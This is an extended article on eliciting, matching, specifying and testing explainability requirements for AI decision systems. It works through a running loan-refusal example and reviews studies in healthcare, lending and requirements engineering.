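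Their study therefore shows that three clinicians at one hospital accepted a graph and took it into account, but nobody measured whether their diagnoses improved. Two of the paper's four authors were also informants, and one of them may benefit financially if the system reaches the market. However, the other two authors collected and analysed the data.

The rule that clinicians saw predictions only after the treatment decision protected the infants, but it also made the clinicians form a judgment before they saw the model's. Miller calls this a form of "cognitive forcing", which earlier experiments found slightly reduces over-reliance. Some of the clinicians' independence may therefore have come from the rule rather than the graph. In everyday use, a clinician who saw "76%" before examining the baby might look for signs that confirmed it.

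The team could test the graph on archived videos of children whose diagnosis is now known. Some clinicians would get the real graph and others a version with the windows shuffled. If both groups found equally many worrying signs in the clips marked as risky, the real graph wouldn't be directing clinicians to those signs.

### Why interviews worked elsewhere

Sporsem and colleagues note that their result conflicts with the study by Obaidi and colleagues, which favoured interviews. But that study didn't test observation, and it compared methods by the number of needs found per hour. By that measure, spending 73 hours in a clinic to arrive at one graph would look very inefficient, even if clinicians wouldn't have used the system without the graph.

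The tasks were also very different. Before seeing the taxonomy, nine employees raised 96 needs about their personnel software, 41 of which concerned domain knowledge, such as what a term means. Asking about a term is easy, but a clinician who recognises cerebral palsy by a gut feeling can't easily describe what would help her check that feeling.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the employees already used the software, while the clinicians first had to answer questions about a system they had never used. Once the clinicians had a working version, Hanne stated her need in one sentence. In a later interview, she said that she would be accountable for the final decision and so had to judge each prediction herself. Giving people something to react to may therefore matter more than whether researchers watch them or ask them questions.

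*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) offers some support for this. The researchers observed hospital care teams at work and asked clinicians to think aloud while using AI interfaces. Participants used the information for everything from interpreting measurements to forming treatment plans, and had detailed preferences about which kinds were useful.

Observation still reveals things that interviews probably wouldn't. For example, a clinician who settles disagreements by replaying a clip and making noises is unlikely to tell an interviewer that she does this.

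The results may also depend on how experienced the users are. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), senior clinicians spent extra time checking and criticising the AI's logic, while junior ones used it to structure their own analysis. Hanne can use a graph to test a prediction, but a trainee might simply accept what it shows. In the loan example, an experienced officer who can compare the score with the file is in a similar position to Hanne. The applicant isn't, because she has no professional assessment of her own to compare with the lender's.

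### A structured procedure with paediatricians

In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) involve experts in a more structured way. Their procedure, DoReMi, consists of domain analysis, requirements elicitation and multi-modal interaction design. They used it to design explanations for a system that would help paediatricians with diagnosis.

1. For the domain analysis, they searched the medical literature and listed 20 pieces of information that an explanation might contain, such as evidence against the diagnosis or similar cases.
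2. To elicit requirements, they gave six paediatricians the file of Miriam, a fictitious seven-year-old with signs of ADHD. The paediatricians rated how important each item would be in seven situations, including explaining a diagnosis to a parent and receiving one from the system.
3. For the interaction design, they turned the items into 12 design patterns. Each pattern states what the user needs to know and shows a sample screen, and the less obvious ones also give reasons for the design. The same six paediatricians then rated the screens in a printed booklet.

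DoReMi is much quicker than spending months in a clinic, and anyone can trace a screen back to the need behind it. Other teams can also reuse its patterns, whereas Sporsem and colleagues warn against transferring evaluative requirements to another field without studying that field first.

But the ratings did little to narrow the list. When the paediatricians imagined receiving a diagnosis from the system, each of the 20 items got the top rating from at least one of them, and the researchers designed screens for all 20. This looks like the why-not mentality again, since nobody had to read the screens with a patient waiting. The paediatricians also expected to need less extensive explanations once they knew the system, but researchers can't test that with a booklet.

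Even so, all six considered it important to see evidence for and against the diagnosis, other possible diagnoses and how certain the system was, whether or not it agreed with them. Their questionnaire answers are very close to Miller's Prudence, so experts can apparently describe some of their evaluative needs if they have a concrete case and a list to choose from. But a list drawn from the literature is unlikely to include a habit like replaying clips. DoReMi allows observation during the domain analysis, so a team could watch experts first and then write the questionnaire.

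The paediatricians also thought a description of the condition mattered more when explaining a diagnosis to a parent than to a colleague. The Norwegian study focused on clinicians, so it provides little evidence of what parents would need to understand about a 76% risk.

### Running such a study

A lender could adapt the Norwegian team's approach for its loan officers:

1. Get permission, and settle when staff may see the system's output. If they record their own decision first, there is an independent judgment to compare with the output.
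2. Watch people work without the system, paying particular attention to how colleagues settle disagreements.
3. Introduce a basic version that handles real cases and gives its output without an explanation. Write down what people ask, what they look at next and what they do.
4. Include cases where the system and its users disagree. The Norwegian team waited until infant 8 for a serious one, but a lender could take old files on which the score and the officer's decision differed.
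5. Add one feature that answers a question users asked, starting with anything the model already calculates, and try it on the next case.
6. Ask users why they think the system gave its output, and compare their answers with what the model can detect.

Several signs suggest that a study like this is failing:

- Users agree with every output and ask nothing, as with the first infant. The cases may be too easy to reveal any needs.
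- Users mention reasons the model can't have had, like the clenched fist. They find the explanation convincing but have misunderstood it.
- After each disagreement, it is always the person who gives way. The system may be replacing their judgment when it should be helping them test it.
- The developers keep building explanations that nobody has asked for, probably because they want those explanations themselves.
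- People stop looking at the evidence. Replaying clips or rereading a file takes time, and a manager who bought the system to speed up work may not allow for it.

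## Matching what is asked for with what can be delivered

A team that has gathered requirements and tried out explanation methods has a list of requirements and a list of methods, each described in different terms. For example, the applicant wants to know how to get approved next time, while the documentation for a method describes how it samples data and how long it takes to run. The team can connect the lists by working out which properties an explanation needs to meet each requirement, then checking which methods produce explanations with those properties.

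| Requirement | Properties it calls for | Attribution for one decision | Counterfactual | Importance of each factor across all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant can spot a mistake in the data the lender used | Covers her case, shows every figure | Yes, if it lists her figures | Only for the figures it changes | No |
| She can name a change within her reach that would lead to approval | Covers her case, gives amounts, respects her limits | No | Partly | No |
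| A regulator can see whether the lender refuses young people more often | Covers all applicants, compares groups | No | No | No |

The lender can meet the last requirement with its records of past decisions, although no explanation method meets it. The second requirement is harder to meet, mostly because of the words "within her reach".

### One card for the method, another for the person

Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, propose describing methods and needs on separate cards. A method's card records which models and data it works with, what its explanations look like, how to run it, and how it produces its results, including whether it gives the same answer each time. The needs card covers the system, the stakeholder's role and background, what they want from the explanation, and constraints such as time and privacy. The team fills in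 the needs card with the help of a questionnaire, which includes questions such as whether the stakeholder wants to know how to change the decision and whether an approximation of the model is acceptable.

Earlier templates mixed the two kinds of information, which led to vague entries. Researchers might write on a method's card that the method protects privacy, but one company may worry about revealing its model and another about revealing its customers' records. With separate cards, researchers can describe a method once and reuse the description, while each project team fills in its own needs card.

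This is how the cards might look for the applicant and a program that searches for counterfactuals:

| Needs card: the applicant | Method card: counterfactual search | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to know how to change the decision | Finds changes that reverse one decision | Yes |
| Must be able to carry out the change | Can change any input unless told otherwise | Only if the lender supplies her limits |
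| Needs the truth about the model | Runs the lender's own formula on each candidate | Yes |
| Has little time and no technical background | Can prefer changes to one or two inputs | Yes |
| Should get the same answer if she asks twice | May start from a random point | Only if the lender fixes the starting point |
| The lender wants to keep its weights secret | Its results can reveal the weights | Conflict |

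Vermeire and colleagues give no general rule for filling in the last column. The relationship between needs and the properties of methods is many-to-many, so they want an expert to match them for each project and record the reasons and drawbacks. That is sensible, but it leaves the hardest step to the expert's judgment. They had refined the needs card on real cases, but still planned to do the matching and show the results to stakeholders.

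Ready-made tables save some of this work. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) includes one that pairs types of method with the people they might suit. For instance, developers and the people who validate models are paired with methods such as LIME, which imitate a model with a simpler one. The paper presents these pairings only as "indicative starting points", which a lender could use to decide what to try first.

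### Scoring ten methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul go further in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* and score the match numerically. They rate ten widely used methods, including SHAP, LIME and the counterfactual method DiCE, on seven properties, from 1 (the method lacks the property) to 5 (it has the property fully). The properties fall into three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity.

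For each article of the act, each property then gets a weight of 1 if it is mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if partly required. Five of the seven properties count for Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

| Property | Group | Weight | SHAP | LIME | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only factors that influenced the result | Faithfulness | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
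| Omits no factor that influenced it | Faithfulness | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Gives similar explanations for similar cases | Robustness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Is hard to manipulate | Robustness | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Is brief | Complexity | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Before calculating anything, the researchers check scope and timing. Article 86 concerns a single past decision, so a method that only describes the whole model scores zero. LIME can only explain particular decisions, so it passes this check but fails the one for Article 11, which requires documentation of the whole system in advance.

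For methods that pass, the calculation has two steps:

Group score = sum of (weight × rating ÷ 5) ÷ sum of weights

Final score = average of the group scores

SHAP scores (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1 for faithfulness, (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 1.5 = 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, an average of 0.80. LIME scores 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 on the same measures, an average of 0.40.

Sovrano and colleagues rated the methods by comparing them with one another, so SHAP's score of 0.8 doesn't mean that it is 80% compliant, and a 5 for faithfulness doesn't mean that an explanation is faithful enough for a court. The scores also can't be used to conclude that SHAP is twice as compliant as LIME, because their ratio depends on where the scale starts. Ratings are divided by 5, so a method that lacks a property is rated 1 and still gets 0.2. If the scale started at zero, SHAP would score 0.75 and LIME 0.25, a ratio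 of three to one.

The ratings are also uncertain. ChatGPT 4o drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues then reviewed the drafts against the literature and changed every one. The final ratings are therefore the researchers' own judgments, though the drafts may have influenced them, and another team could reasonably arrive at different numbers. When the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, the ranking held. They didn't run the same test on the ratings, which seem less reliable than the weights. Behind SHAP, four methods score between 0.67 and 0.68 for Article 86, so changing one rating by one point could reorder them.

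The lender's biggest problem is that none of the seven properties covers whether a person can act on the explanation. DiCE scores 0.67, well below SHAP, although DiCE searches for changes that would lead to approval and SHAP doesn't. The researchers describe the scores as a guide to promising methods and warn that they don't prove compliance. A lender could use the scores to rule out unstable methods but would still have to compare the remaining ones with its own requirements.

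### Four changes the applicant could make

The applicant scored 0.8 and needed 1.5. With a formula this simple, anyone can check what would have made up the difference.

| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 47.5 instead of 30 | 1.5 | Approval |
| Nine years in the job instead of two | 1.5 | Approval |
| No debt instead of 12 | 1.4 | Refusal |
| No debt and one more year in the job | 1.5 | Approval |

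A list of attributions ranks the factors behind a loan refusal, but it doesn't show the applicant how far each one has to move or which changes would work together. If the lender compares her with approved applicants, debt comes second on the list, so she might spend years paying it off and then be refused again. If the lender also gave her the comparison group's averages, she could work out the weights and calculate what she needs to change, but few applicants would.

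With a complicated model, even that wouldn't work. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for fairly flexible models, such as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at telling people how the model would respond to a change. They point out that once somebody has defined the task, running the model many times can work better. For example, the lender's software could rerun the model, raising the applicant's income by 500 euros each time, until the decision changed.

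This result is compatible with SHAP's top rating for faithfulness, because SHAP can accurately divide a score among the factors that produced it without showing what would happen if one of them changed.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often this matters in lending. They trained models on three public datasets and produced explanations that listed up to four factors for each refused applicant, as American lenders commonly do. For a simple model (logistic regression) trained on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations included no factor that could reverse the decision by itself. Removing factors that nobody can change, such as age, reduced SHAP's figure only to 70.3%.

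These percentages make the methods look somewhat worse than they are, because only 41.0% of the refused applicants could have got approval by changing a single factor. Even a perfect method would have failed the other 59.0% on this measure. SHAP listed a useful factor for 22.7% of all refused applicants, or a little over half of those it could have helped. LIME did so for fewer than one in five of them. Both results are poor for explanations that people may use to plan their finances.

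Cheon and colleagues propose scoring each factor by the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. The applicant's debt would score zero, which would at least stop the lender from presenting a change in debt alone as a solution. Her income's score would be less informative because it would depend on which incomes the lender considered possible. About 42% of the range from 30 to 60 leads to approval, compared with 75% of the range from 30 to 100.

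They would also withhold these explanations from people who couldn't get approval by changing one factor. This avoids false hope, but those people may still need an explanation for another reason, such as spotting a mistake in their file.

### What "within her reach" adds

The statement "With an income of 47.5, you would have been approved" is true, but it may be bad advice. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) separates two questions that a refused borrower might ask: what led to the refusal, and how to improve the chances of approval in future. A counterfactual about the past can answer the first question, but the second requires predicting what will happen when the person acts.

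Suppose the applicant finds a new employer who pays 47.5. Her years in the job go back to zero, so her score is 1.9 − 0.6 + 0 = 1.3, and the lender refuses her again. She would need 52.5 in the new job. The formula is still accurate, but it doesn't include how people get higher incomes. The lender has to add the link between income and job changes before it can turn a counterfactual into advice.

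The lender also doesn't know what this particular applicant can do. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) distinguish between hard limits, things a person can't change, and soft limits, which make some changes more difficult than others. Neither is in the lender's data, so they propose asking people about both before generating any recommendations. Someone could mark the factors they can't change and rank the others by difficulty.

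Such limits can rule out most recommendations. Budde and colleagues simulated loan applicants who could change up to four factors: income, savings, and the length and size of the loan. They exhaustively searched only realistic financial profiles.

| Factors each person could change | People for whom the search found a way to approval |
|---|---|
| 4 | 96% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 1 | 22% |

A faster method found a change for 84% of the people who could alter only one factor, but just 26% of its results for that group looked realistic. The researchers had no data on real people's limits and chose them at random, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about actual borrowers. But the decline shows that a lender can't assume a recommendation exists just because the model would accept one in theory.

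Suppose our applicant tells the lender that, over the next year, she could pay off 5 of her debt and expects a pay rise of 2. With another year in the job, she would reach 0.8 + 0.25 + 0.08 + 0.1 = 1.23, so nothing she can do in a year is enough. The lender should tell her so, which will disappoint her but is more useful than advice to earn 47.5.

Asking has drawbacks too. An applicant might have to reveal that she can't work longer hours because she cares for a parent, and she would want assurance that the lender won't use this against her. Budde and colleagues assume people will answer truthfully, since a false answer only gets them unsuitable advice. That reasoning holds only if the answers don't affect the decision.

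The applicant could reach nine years in her job by waiting seven, but the lender may well have a different model by then. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that trends and uncertainty about the future can make a recommendation invalid before the person has completed it, even if the method that produced it was designed to be robust. It also finds that forecasts based on historical data only partly reduce the problem. A lender could promise to honour its advice for a year, which may help an applicant more than a better forecast would.

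### Capable models, simple explanations and very small errors

A requirement can also be impossible because the model is too complicated. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Shrisha Rao argues that no set of rules can allow unrestricted AI capabilities and also guarantee explanations that people can follow with negligible error. The argument rests on four assumptions:

- An explanation is a simpler model that predicts the original model's outputs from the same inputs. "The lender approves anyone who earns at least 45" would count, though it would sometimes be wrong.
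- The complexity of a model is the length of the shortest computer program that does the same thing.
- People can understand programs only up to some fixed length.
- If capabilities are unrestricted, models can be more complex than that limit.

If an explanation matches a model on every input, the explanation's program is also a program for the model, so it cannot be shorter than the model's shortest program. Therefore, once a model is more complex than people can follow, any explanation they can follow must be wrong for at least one input.

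This proves that the error can't be zero, but a lender might accept an explanation that is wrong about one applicant in a million. Rao argues that the error stops being negligible as models become more complex. But the proof relies on a bound on the worst single error, and one wrong case is enough to reach that bound for a yes-or-no decision. So it doesn't show that explanations of complex models must often be wrong.

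The assumptions about people are also debatable. Program length is only a rough guide to how hard something is to understand, since a short program can be baffling and a long list of simple rules can be easy to follow. No general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program, so a lender can't use the theorem to check whether its own model is over the limit. Rao suggests future research on measures that better reflect human thinking.

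The result matters most for promises about a whole model, such as a two-page summary that lets a regulator predict every decision a neural network will make. It matters much less for the applicant's requirement. The statement "With an income of 47.5 and everything else unchanged, the model would approve you" describes one input, so the lender can check it by running the model, however complex the model is. As Günther and colleagues warned, the applicant wouldn't learn from this whether an income of 48 would also be approved, but the statement can be exactly right.

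Rao also shows that an explanation of a model's behaviour close to one case can be far simpler than an explanation of its behaviour everywhere, provided that the model's output changes gradually. Such a local explanation helps with questions about small changes. But if an applicant needs to earn over 50% more, an explanation fitted to her present situation may no longer hold at that higher income.

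The theorem is a good reason to reject requirements for "full explainability" that don't mention error. Rao recommends stating which cases an explanation must cover, how much error is acceptable and what form it should take, depending on the explanation's purpose. For example, a regulator might accept a summary that covers only consumer loans and gets a few decisions in a hundred wrong, but a letter explaining a decision to an applicant has to be correct about her case.

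### When no method fits

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that designers may choose a combination of scope, type, format and interaction that no available method can provide, and then have to revisit those choices. A lender in that position can also reconsider its model and procedures.

**A simpler model** is usually the best option when the explanation is inaccurate or hard to follow. Complicated models can produce advice that nobody would willingly give. In one case from Cheon and colleagues, a person with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approval only by earning at least 581 less. Another, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. A model like the loan formula, in which more income always helps, can't behave this way.

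But a simpler model doesn't always leave more people with a way to get approved. On the FICO data, 22.2% of the people logistic regression refused had no route to approval, compared with 31.3% for a random forest and 53.1% for XGBoost, another method that combines many decision trees. On a larger dataset, logistic regression had the highest share at 15.6%, compared with 11.5% for XGBoost and only 0.2% for the random forest. A lender that wants the people it refuses to have a route to approval should measure this share when it compares models.

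The choice of inputs also affects which changes a lender can suggest. The loan formula does not include the size of the loan, so the applicant gets the same score whether she asks for 5,000 euros or 50,000. Borrowing less might be the easiest change for her to make. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* gives a similar example, in which the bank could approve a borrower who accepted a longer mortgage. If the lender added loan size to its model, it might be able to suggest a change she could make, but it would first have to check that the new model still predicted repayment well.

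The lender could adopt a narrower requirement. It would promise to name the smallest change in each figure that would have led to approval, and to warn applicants that a new job resets their years of employment, but it would no longer promise that the change is within anyone's reach. This is reasonable if the lender tells applicants what the letter leaves out, but less so if it quietly drops "within her reach" because its software can't handle that condition, since the applicant's need hasn't changed.

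A human procedure suits a requirement that depends on facts the model doesn't contain. For example, a loan officer can ask what the applicant is able to change, try different figures in the formula, and suggest a smaller loan or a guarantor. The officer needs the time to do this and the authority to approve the alternative, or the applicant will still be refused.

**Not deploying the model.** If the law requires an explanation and none of the other options can provide it, the lender shouldn't use the model to decide on loans. It may still be able to use the model for something else, such as forecasting how much money it will need for loans next year. This option is realistic only if the lender does the matching before it has paid for the model and retrained its staff.

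### When one person's explanation is another's trade secret

Sometimes an explanation method can meet each requirement separately but not all of them together. For example, a rejected loan applicant needs enough detail to contest the refusal, while the lender may want to hide its formula from competitors and from applicants who would exploit it.

According to Górski, companies have usually disclosed the categories of data, the main factors and the purpose of the model, but not the source code or exact parameters. With a simple model, however, a few counterfactuals can reveal the whole formula. If the letter gives the applicant's score of 0.8, the threshold of 1.5 and the income she would have needed, she can divide the missing 0.7 points by the missing 17.5 thousand euros to get the weight for income, 0.04 per thousand euros. She can work out the weight for time in the job in the same way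 from the seven extra years, and the weight for debt from the combined change.

Leaving out the score and the threshold helps only a little. The applicant could still work out that seven years in the job are worth as much as 17,500 euros of income. Each counterfactual would reveal less about a complicated model, which gives the lender a reason unrelated to accuracy to prefer complexity. If the lender mainly worries that people will lie about how long they have worked somewhere, checking their employment records would work better.

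The lender doesn't have the final say on what is too secret to share, because a data protection authority or court may have to decide. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the Dun & Bradstreet case, the lender also can't rely on a national law that, as a rule, denies access when a trade secret is at stake. A lender can prepare for such a dispute by producing two versions of the explanation, a letter for the applicant and a confidential file for the authority containing the formula and its weights.

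The two versions have to agree, and the same case shows why somebody should check that they do. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU, the referring Austrian court reported that the information given to the customer showed very good credit standing. But the profiling actually used had rated her as unable to pay ten euros a month. The explanation was false, so no balance between secrecy and openness would have made it acceptable. The authority could find this out only by comparing what the customer received with what the company had done.

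Other conflicts involve people outside the dispute. If a similar case would help the applicant, the lender can invent one and run it through the formula, which gives her a true result without showing her another customer's records. The fraud investigators' case is harder, because an honest customer and a fraudster would receive the same letter. The insurer could leave the warning signs out of the letter and have someone who knows them review any complaint, but the honest customer would then have to contest a decision without seeing all the reasons for it. Someone at the company has to decide whether that is acceptable, record why, and be prepared to defend the choice to a regulator who disagrees.

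## Writing requirements that can be tested, and testing them

Once the lender knows which explanations it can deliver, it has to write its promises precisely enough that someone could show it had broken one. "Decisions shall be explained clearly" is too vague, because the lender could print the whole formula in every letter and call it clear, and nobody could prove otherwise.

### From a vague sentence to a test

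The lender can repair the sentence by adding one missing piece at a time.

| Piece | What the lender adds |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Refused applicants with no training in credit scoring |
| Situation | At home with the refusal letter, before deciding whether to reapply |
| Content | The income, debt and years in the job that the lender used, and for each figure the smallest change that would have led to approval by itself, or a statement that no change would |
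| Form | Ordinary sentences in the letter, with no formula or chart |
| Level of detail | At most 150 words, without the weights |
| Pass mark | In a trial with 200 people whom a lender has refused before, at least 80% answer four questions about the letter correctly |

Our applicant's letter would list her income of 30, her debt of 12 and her two years in the job. It would say that an income of 47.5 or nine years in the job would have been enough, but that paying off her debt would not.

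The pass mark is the hardest piece to choose. The lender's first draft required nine out of ten applicants to repeat the letter correctly, but that mainly tests memory. People could repeat the false letter about debt just as easily. It is better to ask them to use what they have read. The trial could describe an applicant with the same figures and ask whether the lender would approve her after each of these changes:

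- Her income rises to 50 in the same job. (Yes, she scores 1.6.)
- She pays off all her debt. (No, 1.4.)
- She stays in her job for five more years. (No, 1.3.)
- She moves to a new job that pays 47.5. (No, 1.3.)

Someone who answers "no" every time gets three out of four right, so only getting all four right should count. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of doing that.

The first question checks whether people can safely draw conclusions that go beyond the letter's exact words. They may not be able to if the model is complex, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also warns. Many people would probably get the last question wrong, because the letter doesn't mention that a new job resets the count of years. The lender would then know, before sending thousands of letters, that the letter needed another sentence.

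A larger trial also gives a more precise estimate of the pass rate. If 18 out of 20 people pass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If 180 out of 200 pass, the range narrows to roughly 85% to 94%.

Sentence templates can show a writer which parts of a requirement are missing, but the writer can still fill them in badly. Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context*, use a template with blanks for the addressee, the aspect, the explainer and the context. They tried it on software that recognises what is happening in an operating room. The original requirement was for "meaningful error messages". The new one specifies the surgeon as the addressee and the user interface as the explainer, but it still requires the explanation to be "in an intuitive and understandable framework",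 which developers couldn't test.

### Ten properties of a well-written requirement

Obaidi and colleagues published a guideline in June 2026 for catching such wording. They screened 70 papers, kept eight that dealt directly with the quality of requirements, and interviewed three software developers, who confirmed the list of properties without adding to it. Removing overlaps left 21 properties. Twenty practitioners then rated how useful each one was and picked the five most and five least important. The guideline includes ten of them.

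| Property | Advice to the writer |
|---|---|
| Unambiguity | Use precise terms and avoid words like "appropriate" |
| Clarity | Write short, active sentences |
| Understandability | Use plain language and keep terms consistent |
| Verifiability | Give measurable criteria |
| Readability | Keep the wording simple |
| Structuredness | Follow the chosen template |
| Singularity | Put one goal in each requirement |
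| Objectivity | Rely on facts that somebody can check, and avoid words like "good" |
| Terminological clarity | Define terms and spell out abbreviations |
| Completeness | State who acts, what triggers the action, what the system does and what should result |

Several of these are hard to tell apart, especially clarity, understandability and readability. Singularity is more useful because the lender would have to split its requirement into parts that can fail separately. A developer could then see, for instance, that the letter has the right content but is too long.

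The most important omission is correctness, which was among the properties that practitioners most often put in their top five. Obaidi and colleagues left it out because checking it takes knowledge of what the stakeholder needs, not just the text of the requirement. That is a fair reason, but it lets a bad requirement follow the guideline perfectly. "When the lender refuses an application, the letter must name the applicant's debt as the reason" is short, singular and easy to verify, but following it would produce the false letter every time.

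The researchers also built the guideline into a tool that uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to draft a requirement, score it on each property and suggest corrections. Six practitioners wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

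A test with six people can show that a tool is usable and may save time, but not how much time it saves. The statistical model gave an estimated saving of 34%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 57%. Everybody also wrote by hand first, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Even if all of it was due to the tool, 26 seconds is very little compared with the time it takes to find out what applicants need.

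Eighteen software developers then compared the two sets of requirements, and their judgments showed no significant difference in quality. When asked which version would be easier to implement, they chose the tool's 124 times and the handwritten one 107 times, and rated them equal 93 times. With so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference, so the result doesn't show that the versions are equally good. The developers also only read the requirements and didn't build anything from them.

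The tool's worst requirements lack details that it can't supply. One was for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand, but it didn't specify which parts were confusing or when the explanations should appear. As with the Spotify reviews, the model had only a user's review to work from.

### Ordinary requirements practice at Daimler Truck

Practitioners who know their own system well also have trouble. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, a preliminary report from July 2026, describes a study of eight practitioners at Daimler Truck. They thought aloud as they collected, wrote up and checked explainability requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a legally required safety feature. At each step, three small groups used three different standard techniques. The practitioners had trouble stating needs at the first step, and this carried over into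 the other two.

| Step | Technique | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Structured sentences | Requirements overlapped with fairness and transparency, and nobody was sure how to measure them |
| Writing | Use case diagrams | Explainability affects many functions at once, so the diagrams left much of it out |
| Writing | Graphs of goals that support or hinder each other | They showed trade-offs but were hard to manage |
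| Checking | Structured user feedback | The requirements were too vague to assess |
| Checking | Walkthroughs | Requirements lacked detail, and some stakeholders were missing |
| Checking | Comparison with the law | Legal terms were unclear, and no lawyer took part |

When the practitioners checked the requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help anyone, because the requirements contained no measurable criteria. A lender could avoid this by writing its four trial questions at the same time as the requirement.

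Only two or three people used each technique, so the study can't rank the techniques. It also didn't compare explainability requirements with other kinds, such as security or usability requirements, which might have caused similar problems. The participants were engineers and researchers, not drivers, so the study shows how hard it is to specify explanations but not which explanations drivers need.

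Researchers have given these later steps less attention. A mapping study by Mancine and colleagues found that most work concerns eliciting and analysing requirements, with less on specifying, validating and managing them. Counts from Kücherer and colleagues are little use here because their text and table disagree. The text reports 13 studies on elicitation and only two on documentation, but the table gives 12 for documentation.

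### Three levels of testing

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim divided tests of explanations into three levels, each of which requires more resources and is closer to real use than the one before. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) builds on this scheme.

| Level | How the lender could test its letters | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measures computed without people | Software runs every change that a letter mentions through the formula | Whether anyone understands the letter |
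| Simplified tasks with lay people | People answer the four questions about an invented applicant | How people read when the money and the refusal are their own |
| Real tasks with real users | Refused applicants get different letters, and the lender records who finds mistakes, who reapplies and who gets approved | Harm that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts |

The first level takes little enough effort to run on every letter, and it would catch the false one. But some standard measures work badly for particular kinds of explanation. *Requirements Modeling and Elicitation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Based on i** (Navarro, Lavalle and colleagues, 2024) includes three: identical cases must get identical explanations, similar cases must get similar ones, and different cases must never get the same one. Suppose another applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and one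 year in her job. Like the first applicant, she scores 0.8 and needs an income of 47.5. If both women's letters said this, both would be correct, but they would break the third rule.

Researchers often assume that a better score at the first level means better understanding at the second. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by showing 200 people wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. A heat map on each line highlighted the part that had decided its class. Under the true rule, a peak meant one class and a valley the other, but the lines had so many peaks and valleys that people needed the heat map to find the one that mattered.

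The researchers shifted the highlighting so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right area, with a different group for each level. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| Share of the right area highlighted | Average correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
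| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The accuracy of the explanation clearly mattered, but the benefit was not proportional to it. Raising accuracy from 55% to 70% brought no meaningful improvement, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A developer could therefore publish an increase from 55% to 70% that might not help users.

Even when the highlighting was fully correct, only 23 of the 51 people who saw it got at least 80% of the predictions right, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. The lender's letter is much easier to read than a heat map on an unlabelled line, but these results are still a good reason to run a small pilot before committing to a pass mark of 80%.

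Results from simplified tasks also may not carry over to real ones. Liao, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and others, which found that asking people to predict a model's output is a poor way to measure how well they will do a real task with its help. The lender's four questions have the same weakness, because they can show that a letter is confusing but not that it helps, which only a trial with real refusals can show.

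### Different uses, different criteria

The right test also depends on what the explanation is for. In a 2022 study, Liao and colleagues asked 35 experts on explainability and 32 crowd workers with investing experience to rate 12 criteria from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important), separately for several uses of an explanation. Here are the combined averages for five of the criteria and three of the uses.

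| Criterion | Judging what an AI can do | Making a decision with its help | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Helps decide what to do next | 3.78 | 3.97 | 3.34 |
| Shows how certain the AI is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |

A loan officer making a decision doesn't need an explanation with complete coverage. An auditor does, and will accept one that takes longer to understand. If the lender used the same pass mark to test one explanation for both, the mark would probably be too low for one of them.

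Both groups also gave high ratings to explanations that state their limits, which few existing methods produce. They disagreed on other points. Experts valued being able to ask follow-up questions when making a decision, while the crowd workers cared more than the experts did about explanations tailored to them.

These ratings are opinions from people imagining a situation, so they have the biases of stated needs. Nobody in the study used an explanation to do anything. None of the uses was contesting a decision, so the study doesn't cover the refused applicant's situation. The ratings can help a lender choose what to measure first, but the lender can't use them to determine whether a letter works.

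### Liking an explanation and doing better with it

Many studies only ask people what they think of an explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people saw a language model's explanations of charts about an AI model. In written comments, 80 (62.5%) described better understanding, more trust or both. The comments don't show whether those people understood the model any better.

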